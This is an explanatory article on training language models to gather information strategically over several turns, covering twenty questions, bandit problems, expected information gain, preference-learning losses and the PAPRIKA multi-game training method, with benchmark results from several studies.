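# Training language models on multi-turn tasks to gather information strategically

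## What does it mean to gather information strategically over several turns?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In everyday use it mostly answers a request in one reply, which works when the request contains everything the answer depends on. But when a customer's internet connection has failed, a useful first step is to find out which lights on the router are on. Since 2024, several research groups have trained language models on tasks where the deciding facts are missing at the start, such as guessing games, puzzles, simulated customer service and search. The model has to ask, probe or test before it commits to an answer. Most of these groups used open models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their findings may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

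In this work, a player gathers information strategically when it chooses an action for what the reply will make possible later, even though another action offers more immediately.

### A hidden answer and a late reward

The game of twenty questions has nearly all the elements of gathering information strategically. One player knows a hidden word, and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to find it. The terms for describing such a game come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The agent, here the language model, chooses actions, and the environment replies to them. One action and its reply make a turn. An episode is one attempt at one hidden word, from the first turn to success, failure or the turn limit. Sometimes the model gets a trial, which is a series of episodes on the same hidden word, and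 keeps the record of earlier episodes in its context, the text it can read while it works. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "task" for a single hidden answer, such as the word "apple", and "task group" for all the games that share the same rules.

The reward usually comes only at the end. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) gave 0 points for a lost game and 1 point for a game won within five turns, and took off 0.02 for each further turn. A win on the twentieth turn still earned 0.70, so the score penalised delay much less than failure, which favours a careful questioner. A reward for the result alone is called an outcome reward. It makes it hard for a training method to credit individual questions, because an excellent question on turn 3 earns nothing on that turn.

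*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is an early set of eight text tasks for reinforcement learning, and later researchers took twenty questions and guess my city from it. In guess my city, the guesser tries to identify the other player's home town and can also ask open questions, for instance about a favourite local dish. The trained models were versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but a comparison between two versions of a maze game still matters. In one version, the environment's replies gave the model its own position and that of the goal, while in the other they gave only the neighbouring walls. On a scale where 50 is the average of the training data and 100 is the best possible result, the strongest method dropped from 99.9 to 76.3 without the positions, and a standard reinforcement learning method dropped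 from 79.7 to 42.4. Researchers call the harder maze partially observable, because the agent sees only part of its situation and has to work out the rest from what it has seen so far.

Under partial observability, an action can earn reward, provide information, or do both. Exploration is acting to learn something useful later, and exploitation is acting on what one already knows to gain reward now. The bandit problem isolates the conflict between them. A player faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs. If one machine has paid out on six of ten pulls and another has failed on its only pull, the first looks better, but a single failure is weak evidence and the second may be the best machine. How much exploring makes sense depends on how many pulls remain, since the player can't use anything learned on the last pull. It also depends on how the player is scored. Tajwar and colleagues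 used a version in which the model tries the machines for a fixed number of turns and then names the best one. Only that final choice affects the score, so pulling a bad machine uses up a turn but has no other penalty.

### How much a question brings

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

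A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally likely answers have 4. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the reply minus the entropy after it. The questioner does not know the reply in advance and so has to plan with the average over possible replies, the expected information gain. For a truthful yes-or-no reply with probability $p$ of "yes", this comes to

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

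which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, account for wrong replies in their formula for expected gain. In their version of Battleship, a Captain may either ask about the hidden ships or fire at a square, and a Spotter who sees the board answers yes or no. If the Spotter gives the wrong reply with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected gain falls to $h(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p) - h(\varepsilon)$. Even a low error rate reduces the gain noticeably. In the guessing games of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the replies, and volunteers who checked 300 of them for each data set found about 3 per cent wrong. If those errors were simple swaps of yes and no, the best possible question would yield about 0.81 bits instead of 1.

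Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers, replies are truthful, and the game ends when the player names the right answer. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of winning immediately. It also provides about 0.34 bits of information on average, because a correct guess removes all 4 bits of uncertainty, while a wrong one leaves 15 answers and removes only 0.09 bits. A question that splits the answers into two groups of eight can't win on that turn, but it always provides 1 bit.

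Over a whole game, naming the answers one by one takes 8.5 turns on average. A player who instead halves the set in each of the first three turns has two answers left, then needs one or two guesses. This takes 4.5 turns on average, the lowest average possible. The table gives the average number of turns still needed at each stage if the player names an answer or asks a halving question now, then plays as well as possible.

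| Answers left | Gain from naming one | Turns needed if naming now | Gain from halving | Turns needed if halving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.34 bits | 5.13 | 1 bit | 4.5 |
| 8 | 0.54 bits | 3.88 | 1 bit | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.81 bits | 2.5 | 1 bit | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.5 | 1 bit | 2 |

Good play includes knowing when to stop asking and guess. With two possible answers left, a guess and a question give the same information, because a wrong guess also reveals the answer, but only the guess can win immediately. Asking first to be certain takes half a turn more on average. With three left, a case the halving path skips, guessing is also better, averaging 2 turns against 2.33 for asking. With four left, the two choices tie.

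A turn limit also matters, because information is useful only if enough turns remain to use it. With only two turns, asking one question and then guessing wins 1 time in 8, the same as two blind guesses. With five turns, halving the possibilities with each question before guessing always wins, whereas blind guessing wins 5 times in 16.

Expected information gain alone cannot determine when to stop asking questions, so Grand and colleagues add a rule for choosing between a question and a shot. The Captain takes the chance of a hit next turn after the best available question, multiplies it by a discount factor between 0 and 1, and asks the question if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. The rule looks only one turn ahead. In the 16-answer game with no discount, a player following it would ask a question even with two answers left, because a correct guess would be certain next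 turn but has only an even chance now. The comparison leaves out that a player who guesses wrong can still win next turn. This omission matters less in Battleship, where questions and shots have separate limits.

The best question also depends on the reward, and it isn't always the most informative one. *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* (Nica, 2015) works out perfect play for the two-player board game, in which the first player to narrow the candidates down to one wins. Halving the candidates with each question gives the lowest average number of questions, and it is right for a player who is level or ahead, but a player who is far behind should gamble. If a player has 16 candidates left and the opponent has two, the opponent will win on their next turn. A halving question can't prevent that, while betting on a single candidate wins 1 time in 16.

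### What training does to a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already use language. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect transcripts of good play and adjust the model's parameters (weights) so that it gives a higher probability to the moves in them. Only the model's own words count as moves to learn, and the environment's replies serve as context. Abdulhai and colleagues use the older name, behavioural cloning, which fits because the model learns to copy the play in the transcripts. The transcripts do not mark which question decided the game, and they contain no examples of what to avoid.

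Preference learning trains the model on bad examples as well as good ones. Tajwar and colleagues let a model play the same task many times, take the episode that succeeded in the fewest turns, and pair it with one that failed or took much longer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better episode more likely relative to the worse one, measured against the model's original probabilities. Because DPO depends only on the gap between the two episodes, the good one can become less likely as long as the bad one's probability falls faster. Tajwar and colleagues guard against this by adding the supervised objective to the DPO objective.

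In standard online reinforcement learning, the model plays with its current weights, receives a reward, and is updated to favor whatever earned more. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares complete transcripts on the same task. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the winning transcript gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Every move in a transcript receives the same advantage, so a pointless question in the winning game becomes more likely along with the good ones, and only many repetitions can separate them. If all four attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

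*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, while meta-reinforcement learning produces a learning procedure that in turn produces a policy. In the survey's example, a robot cook trained in one kitchen can memorise where the pots are, but one trained across many kitchens has to learn how to find the pots in a kitchen it has never seen. A language model does this finding out in context, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context adaptation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning may also sample many attempts at one task, but those attempts are independent. In the paper's own method, each attempt follows the earlier ones and can build on them, and earlier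 moves get credit for the later successes they helped bring about.

### Three trades

A player has to give something up to gain information, and how much can vary a good deal. The smallest sacrifice is an early turn, given up for a better later turn in the same episode, as when a player uses a turn to halve 16 possible answers. The loss and the benefit both fall within one attempt, so a reward for winning that attempt already accounts for them.

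An agent can also use an early attempt at a task to gather information for a later attempt at the same task. According to Jiang and colleagues, the best plan for most navigation tasks in which the agent cannot see the whole map is to explore in the first episode to find the target, then go to it as directly as possible in the second. Whether this plan is worthwhile depends on how the trial is scored. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), each trial starts with an exploration episode, and the aim is to maximise reward in the episodes after it. Beck and colleagues observe that agents are encouraged to explore more riskily when reward is not counted during this initial period than when it counts from the first step.

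Jiang and colleagues count all the episodes but shrink the later ones. If $g_0, g_1, g_2$ are the rewards from three successive episodes, the trial is worth

$$G = g_0 + \gamma g_1 + \gamma^2 g_2 ,$$

leaving aside a similar discount for turns within an episode. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the cross-episode discount. The 16-answer game shows what it does. Let each episode last two turns, allow two episodes on the same hidden answer, and end the trial at the first success. A player who halves once and then guesses wins the first episode 1 time in 8 and the second a further 1 time in 4. A player who spends both opening turns on questions cannot win the first episode, but enters the second with four answers left and two guesses, and wins half the time. The two plans are worth $1/8 + \gamma/4$ and $\gamma/2$, which are equal at $\gamma = 1/2$. At 0.6, the default with which Jiang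 and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, sacrificing the first attempt is slightly better, 0.30 against 0.275. At 0.4 it is worse.

At the extreme, an agent sacrifices a whole task to gather information for a different one. For example, a support agent might put one customer through needless tests in order to serve the next customer faster. The usual form of meta-reinforcement learning doesn't reward this. In Beck and colleagues' formulation, the objective adds up reward within one trial, and each new task begins a new trial, so reward earned on a later task doesn't count towards choices made on the current one. Lin and colleagues likewise reward a trial for the number of times the model solves that one task.

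Calling a model "myopic" therefore requires saying whether it neglects later turns, later episodes or later tasks. A model that asks perfect questions in every game may still be myopic about episodes, never risking a first attempt to improve a second, and a model that handles repeated attempts well may ignore every task but the current one. Training a model to be patient on one of these timescales could in principle make it patient on the others, as a disposition that appears without prompting and outside the training tasks. The training objectives don't require this, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

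## How well do language models explore without special training?

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used the bandit problem to test how well language models explore without further training, which provides a baseline for judging what training adds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 were each given a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward on 60 per cent of presses and the other four on 40 per cent, and the model had 100 presses to earn as much reward as it could. It could learn which button was best only from the prompt, which contained the rules and the results of earlier presses.

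With success rates this close, early results are often misleading. If a player tries each button once, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the best button fails while at least one of the others succeeds. A greedy player, who always presses the button with the highest average so far, may then never return to the best one. In 48 per cent of simulated games, a greedy algorithm never pressed the best button during the second half. The same happened in only 1 to 2 per cent of games with two standard bandit algorithms, which keep returning to buttons they have little evidence about.

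GPT-4 had the same problem as the greedy algorithm. With a plain prompt, it never pressed the best button in the second half of five games out of ten. In a longer test with 500 presses, it abandoned the best button in more than 60 per cent of games. Extra presses don't help in such a game, because the model no longer collects evidence about that button. The problem didn't show up in the earnings at 100 presses. GPT-4's median score was higher than that of either standard algorithm, because when it found the best button early, it wasted few presses on the others.

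GPT-4 failed in the opposite way when Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked it for a probability for each button and then picked a button at random using those probabilities. It pressed all five buttons at similar rates until the end, so it kept exploring but made little use of what it had learned.

Only one of ten set-ups for GPT-4 avoided both failures. Its prompt hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation, and gave the number of presses and average payoff for each button instead of the full list of results. It also asked the model to reason step by step and repeated that request at the end. Without the repeated request, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in three games out of ten. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed with every prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models might need fine-tuning to explore in more complex settings. Later groups fine-tuned models on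 bandits.

### Settling too early

In a bandit game, trying a bad button costs reward. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, removed that cost by counting only the best result a model found within a fixed number of turns. They used three tasks:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at one position per turn. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak about four times as high.
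- In TreeSearch, the model explores a tree of 772 points, moving only to neighbours of points it has already visited. Some branches offer good rewards early and then stall, while others start low and keep climbing.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that depends on four variables, so a model that misses it can't score above a third of the maximum.

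For each task, the researchers also wrote a simple program to compare with the models. The HillSearch program spends 80 per cent of its turns on points spread over the whole range, then searches near the best of them. The table gives average results, where 1 is the best possible. In each cell, the first figure is for a single run of 48 turns and the second is for the best of four independent runs of 12 turns.

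| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Simple program, single run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In single runs, every model did worse than the simple program on every task. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.33 on HillSearch, where the low hills are worth about a quarter of the maximum, so it missed the high peak in most runs. In one failed run, it spread its first six queries across the curve and then placed the other 42 around lower hills. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better than the small Qwen models on HillSearch and MaxSatSearch but worse on TreeSearch. With more turns, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini improved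 more slowly than the simple programs did.

Splitting the turns into separate runs often helped, even though one long run could make every query that the four short runs make. Splitting can help because the models use extra turns badly. Suppose the chance of success grows with the square root of the number of turns, from 20 per cent in 12 turns to 40 per cent in 48. Four separate runs of 12 turns then have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. A fresh start also gives a model that commits early to a branch another chance to choose the right one. However, splitting made no difference to Qwen3-4B on TreeSearch and slightly lowered GPT-5's result on MaxSatSearch.

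GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort, so these figures may understate what it can do. Among the smaller versions, more reasoning raised GPT-5-nano's result on HillSearch from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 0.77 to 0.58.

### Asking too little

Reasoning made a much clearer difference in a guessing game. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) adapted the game Guess My City to the 40 most populous cities in the world. The model had 30 yes-or-no questions to identify the chosen city, starting from an uncertainty of 5.32 bits. Qwen3-8B, which can write out its reasoning before a reply or answer directly, won 94 per cent of its games with reasoning and 8 per cent without. Its average information gain per question was 0.41 bits with reasoning and 0.17 without, both well below the maximum of 1 bit.

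Late questions that could add almost nothing lowered the average to 0.17 bits, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the questions were poor from the start. By the end of the games without reasoning, the replies had removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average, which corresponds to one or two remaining cities, but the model still failed to name the right one. This may be partly because it didn't have the list of 40 cities and so couldn't tell how far the replies had narrowed it. When Pedrozo and colleagues showed it the remaining cities on every turn, it won 77 per cent of games without reasoning and all of them with reasoning.

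Written reasoning isn't essential for this game. Llama-3.1-8B answered directly and won 81 per cent of games without the list. Tajwar and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of the same model on several kinds of game. That version gained slightly more information per question (0.40 bits against 0.35) but won slightly fewer games (78 per cent). Both differences are small enough to be chance.

Many different questions can lead to the right city, but *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied problems in which the model needs several particular facts. The paper uses $k$ for the smallest number of missing facts that is certain to settle the answer. For example, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the model can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers, the model may need all three facts, so $k = 3$.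 Sometimes one fact is enough, since a "yes" to gills identifies the shark.

The problems cover logic, mathematics, gene regulation and medical diagnosis, plus the open-ended game of twenty questions. The models include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and open models with 4 billion parameters or more. Huang and colleagues recorded separately whether a model had obtained enough information and whether its answer was right, because a model can often guess the answer. On an earlier medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60 to 70 per cent of cases correctly before asking anything.

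Performance fell as $k$ rose. In the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that facts were missing, but they misjudged how many. With two facts missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When the researchers asked them to choose all the necessary facts in advance, no model picked the exact set in more than 40 per cent of problems with two missing facts, or 20 per cent with three. Telling the models the correct number helped only a little. The models could solve the same problems when they had all the facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask for.

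A useless first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, games that began this way ended with enough information at a rate within 5 percentage points of games with a useful first question. Persistence mattered more on harder problems. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and obtaining enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as $k$ increased.

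In the medical problems, the order of questions also mattered, because one finding determines which test is relevant next. For instance, acute pelvic pain calls for a different examination than chronic pelvic pain. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate diagnoses even when they eventually obtained every necessary fact. The loss in accuracy was greater when more facts were missing and when the researchers added more irrelevant facts that the model could ask about.

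### Games without instructions

In all these tests, the model knew the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark that gives it neither. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to find out by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed all its levels.

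The scoring penalises wasted actions. The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as a typical successful human to finish a level scores 25 per cent on that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of a game's five levels, in as many actions as the human, scores 6.7 per cent for the game. In March 2026, the best model on the foundation's list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

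Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which also preserves its private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With the second harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

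Astra's efficiency shows that at least one language model can explore unfamiliar environments. This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4 and the small open models, which are different systems. As ARC Prize points out, Astra's result also covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals.

Astra's result can't show how well a model explores without special training, because the scores don't reveal which training produced the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Practice on similar games may also have contributed. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can raise a score by training a model on many artificial lookalikes, without improving it at anything else. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. When Gemini 3 was tested, its reasoning used the correct numerical code for the puzzles'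 colours, although the prompt did not contain it. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on games of the same type.

### Why models might explore badly

One possible cause is training on single replies. If training rewards each reply separately, a question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible later. The model may also learn to commit to an answer before it has enough evidence if the people or programs that grade replies favour those that sound certain.

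Some of the behaviour fits these explanations. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 per cent. Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a wrong theory and stick to it. In one game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character, then carried the mistake into the second level and got stuck. GPT-5.5 often described the right idea but kept switching to others, comparing one game in turn to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A preference for confident answers doesn't explain this switching, or GPT-4's habit of pressing every button at similar rates. Observations like these can't confirm either cause. A proper test would compare copies of one model that differ only in whether training rewarded single replies, or only in whether it rewarded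 confidence.

Researchers have tested more directly whether models use long histories poorly, by changing what they see of those histories. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the full list of results back into their one successful prompt, the share of games in which GPT-4 abandoned the best button rose from 3 to 12 per cent. This is weak evidence, because with 40 games in each condition the rise is from about one game to five. JafariRaviz and colleagues found a larger effect when they periodically replaced Qwen2.5-7B's transcript with a summary. With six summaries, its result on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summaries also identified unexplored parts of the curve and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so better memory may explain only part of the improvement.

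OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the older history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the main comparison changes both settings together. The test shows that losing history lowers the model's score, which is a different problem from failing to use history that is still in the context.

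Huang and colleagues tested how well models use information, separately from how well they gather it, by giving several models the same finished game of twenty questions and asking each for the answer. Stronger models identified the hidden object more often. They may have drawn better conclusions from the questions and replies, or known more about the objects.

The visual layout of ARC-AGI-3 may also be an obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, as closely as the spatial puzzles allowed. Humans needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception is not the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers added a harness with hand-written strategies. On another game, the model still scored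 0 with the same harness.

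## How can one model be trained on many guessing and reasoning games at once?

A language model can get better at bandit problems by imitating an algorithm that already plays them well. Tajwar and colleagues point out that most tasks have no such algorithm, and that nobody can collect training data for every task a model might meet. Their method, PAPRIKA, has the model play many kinds of game and then trains it to favour its own better episodes over its worse ones. The aim is for the model to learn a general strategy for gathering information, which it can use on a new task without further changes to its weights. All the training used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

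### Ten groups of games

In four of the ten task groups, a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, plays the environment because the replies require general knowledge. It answers yes or no in twenty questions and describes its character's home town in guess my city. In customer service, it plays a customer who has little technical knowledge and a problem such as a beeping refrigerator. It has access to the remedy but only reports the result of each fix the agent suggests. In murder mystery, it plays the witnesses and suspects and describes whatever the detective inspects.

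In the other six groups, a computer program gives the replies, because fixed rules determine them:

- In Wordle, the model guesses a five-letter word and learns which letters are right and which are in the right place.
- In Mastermind, it guesses a four-digit code and learns how many digits are right, but not which ones.
- In Battleship, it fires at squares to find three ships. Unlike the Captain in the version by Grand and colleagues, it can't ask questions.
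- In Minesweeper, it uncovers squares that show how many neighbouring squares contain mines, and it loses if it uncovers a mine.
- In the bandit game, it tries the machines 20 times and then names the best one.
- In cellular automata, it sees up to three rows of zeros and ones, along with the row that each turns into. It has to find a rule that produces these changes. A cell's new value depends on its old value and its two neighbours, which gives 256 possible rules.

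The table lists the size of each group and the training data that came out of it.

| Task group | Who replies | Turn limit | Training tasks | Tasks won at least once | Winning episodes used | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 1,499 | 84.0% | 6,257 | 1,259 |
| Guess my city | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 500 | 95.8% | 2,576 | 479 |
| Customer service | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 628 | 96.0% | 1,467 | 603 |
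| Murder mystery | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 203 | 95.1% | 435 | 193 |
| Wordle | Program | 6 | 1,515 | 45.3% | 1,453 | 687 |
| Cellular automata | Program | 6 | 1,000 | 73.7% | 1,780 | 715 |
| Mastermind | Program | 12 | 1,000 | 38.9% | 889 | 389 |
| Battleship | Program | 20 | 1,000 | 39.8% | 614 | 390 |
| Minesweeper | Program | 20 | 1,000 | 46.6% | 1,089 | 465 |
| Bandit | Program | 21 | 81 | 100% | 621 | 80 |

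Some of these games don't require the model to gather information. In cellular automata, any rule that reproduces the examples wins, so the model has everything it needs from the start. After a wrong guess, the program shows what the guessed rule would produce, which the model could have worked out already. Better play in this game therefore reflects better reasoning rather than better exploration.

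### From games to training data

Llama played each training task 20 times, except in Mastermind, where it won so rarely that it played each task 100 times. Comparing attempts at a task is useful only if they differ. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one at random according to the probabilities it assigns. To make the attempts vary more, Tajwar and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, to 1.5. A model can become incoherent at such a high temperature, so they also excluded any token with less than 0.3 times the probability of the most likely one. For example, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the model can't draw any token with a probability below 0.15.

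The method can reinforce good play only if good play appears in these samples. Llama failed all 100 attempts at 61 per cent of the Mastermind codes, so those codes contributed nothing to the training. Tajwar and colleagues therefore expect the method to work less well with a weaker starting model.

Training then had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 17,181 winning episodes. A task could supply several episodes if they took different numbers of turns. Slightly more than half of the episodes came from twenty questions and guess my city.

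The second stage was preference learning on 5,260 pairs of episodes, with at most one pair per task. Each pair combined the quickest win on a task with a randomly chosen worse episode. Choosing at random gave more varied data and better results than always using the worst episode. When the researchers used several pairs per task, the probability of the preferred episodes was more likely to fall during training.

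A rule that selects the single fastest win favours luck over careful questioning. In the game with 16 equally likely answers, suppose the model guesses blindly in ten attempts and halves the possibilities in ten others. Halving can't win before turn 4, but each blind attempt has a 3 in 16 chance of winning within three turns. There is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the ten blind attempts does so, in which case the method would select a lucky guess as the example to imitate. This bias may be small in practice, because lucky guesses are much rarer in games with thousands of possible answers and the training data cover many tasks.

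Pairing is also flawed in Minesweeper because the program places the mines only after the first move, so the two episodes in a pair may have different hidden layouts. When they do, a good sequence of moves on one board is weak evidence of what would have worked on the other. Tajwar and colleagues left these pairs in the data and saw no significant effect on performance.

### What the loss rewards

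A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For one pair of episodes, the loss in the multi-turn version of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}-\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}\right).$$

The letters $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing episodes. On turn $t$, the model writes the message $a_t$ given the history $h_t$. The fraction divides the probability of that message under the current weights, $\pi_\theta$, by its probability under a fixed copy of the initial model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its logarithm is positive if training has made the message more likely and negative if less likely. Summing the logarithms over all turns gives the change for the whole episode. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$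 maps the difference between the two episodes' sums to a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how sharply that number responds to the difference. The loss falls as the winning episode gains probability relative to the losing one.

As in supervised fine-tuning, only the model's own messages count toward the loss. Otherwise the model would also learn to imitate the customer or the program that reports hits and misses.

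Each sum covers the whole episode, so DPO, like GRPO, gives a wasted question in a winning game as much credit as a useful one. Tajwar and colleagues show a game in which the fine-tuned model had to identify an orca. The model learned from its first question that the animal was a mammal, wasted turn 6 asking whether it was a shark, and still won on turn 9. If this game were the winning half of a training pair, the loss would reinforce the shark question along with the rest.

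DPO alone also allows the winning episode to become less likely. If training doubles the probability of the winning episode and halves that of the losing one, the ratio between them grows by a factor of four. It grows by the same factor if the winning episode becomes half as likely and the losing one falls to an eighth of its original probability, so the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

The supervised loss that Tajwar and colleagues add tells the two cases apart:

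$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the model's tokens in the winning episode, so it falls only if that episode becomes more likely. The two losses have equal weight.

### Choosing which tasks to practise

In this method, playing the games takes more time than updating the weights. If every attempt at a task ends the same way, the model has no better and worse episodes to compare, and the time spent playing is wasted. Tajwar and colleagues therefore designed a curriculum, a rule for choosing which tasks to practise next.

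The method measures how much a task can teach by dividing the standard deviation of the model's results by their mean. In twenty questions, the result is the number of turns an attempt takes, and a failure counts as 20. The example below uses three hidden words with four attempts each and omits the method's small correction for sample size.

| Hidden word | Turns in each attempt | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
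|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always found quickly | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Sometimes found quickly | 6, 9, 13, 20 | 12 | 6.06 | 0.50 |
| Never found | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The word the model sometimes finds quickly gets the highest ratio. The model's 6-turn win and 20-turn failure on that word would make an informative pair, while the word it never finds has no winning episode.

Dividing by the mean is meant to make tasks with different reward scales comparable, but its effect depends on how the result is measured. If it is measured in turns, the same spread gives a higher ratio for words that the model finds quickly. If it is a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the ratio would be $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the chance of winning. That is 1 for a task that the model wins half the time and 4.4 for one that it wins once in 20 attempts, so the curriculum would favour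 tasks that the model almost never wins. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the measure could also work for online reinforcement learning, where rewards of 0 and 1 are common, but they tested it only with turn counts.

Measuring the ratio for a task means playing that task, which is the expense that a curriculum should reduce. Tajwar and colleagues get around this by assuming that similar tasks can teach similar amounts. They sort the tasks into sets and treat each set as a slot machine, with the ratio for a randomly drawn task as its payoff. Choosing the next set then becomes a bandit problem, for which they use a standard algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB). It picks the set with the highest value of

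$$\text{average ratio so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks already drawn from that set and $N$ is the number drawn from all the sets together. The second term is large for sets that the algorithm has rarely tried.

Suppose it has drawn eight easy words with an average ratio of 0.30, eight medium words with an average of 0.45, and four hard words with an average of 0.35. The three sets' values are 1.17, 1.32 and 1.57. It draws the next word from the hard set because four words are too few for a reliable estimate, even though the medium set has the highest average so far. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the averages matter more.

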